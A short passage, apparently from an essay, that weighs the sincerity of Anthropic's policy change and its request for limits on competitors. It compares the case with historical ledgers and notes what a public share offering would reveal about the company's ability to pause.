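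Anthropic's change of policy is harder to classify. Seven months later, Amodei asked for a limit on his competitors. An owner who was using competition as an excuse would have no obvious reason to do that, though he could do it safely if he expected the government to refuse. Anthropic would give stronger evidence of sincerity by supporting a binding law that hurt it more than its rivals, or by continuing to ask for limits after it had fallen behind.

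Anthropic's accounts would also help, as Greg's ledgers helped historians check what he had told the factory commissioners. The company has submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator, and if it sells shares to the public, it will have to publish its costs and profits. Outsiders could then estimate how long it could have afforded to pause in 2026, but not how many customers it would have lost.
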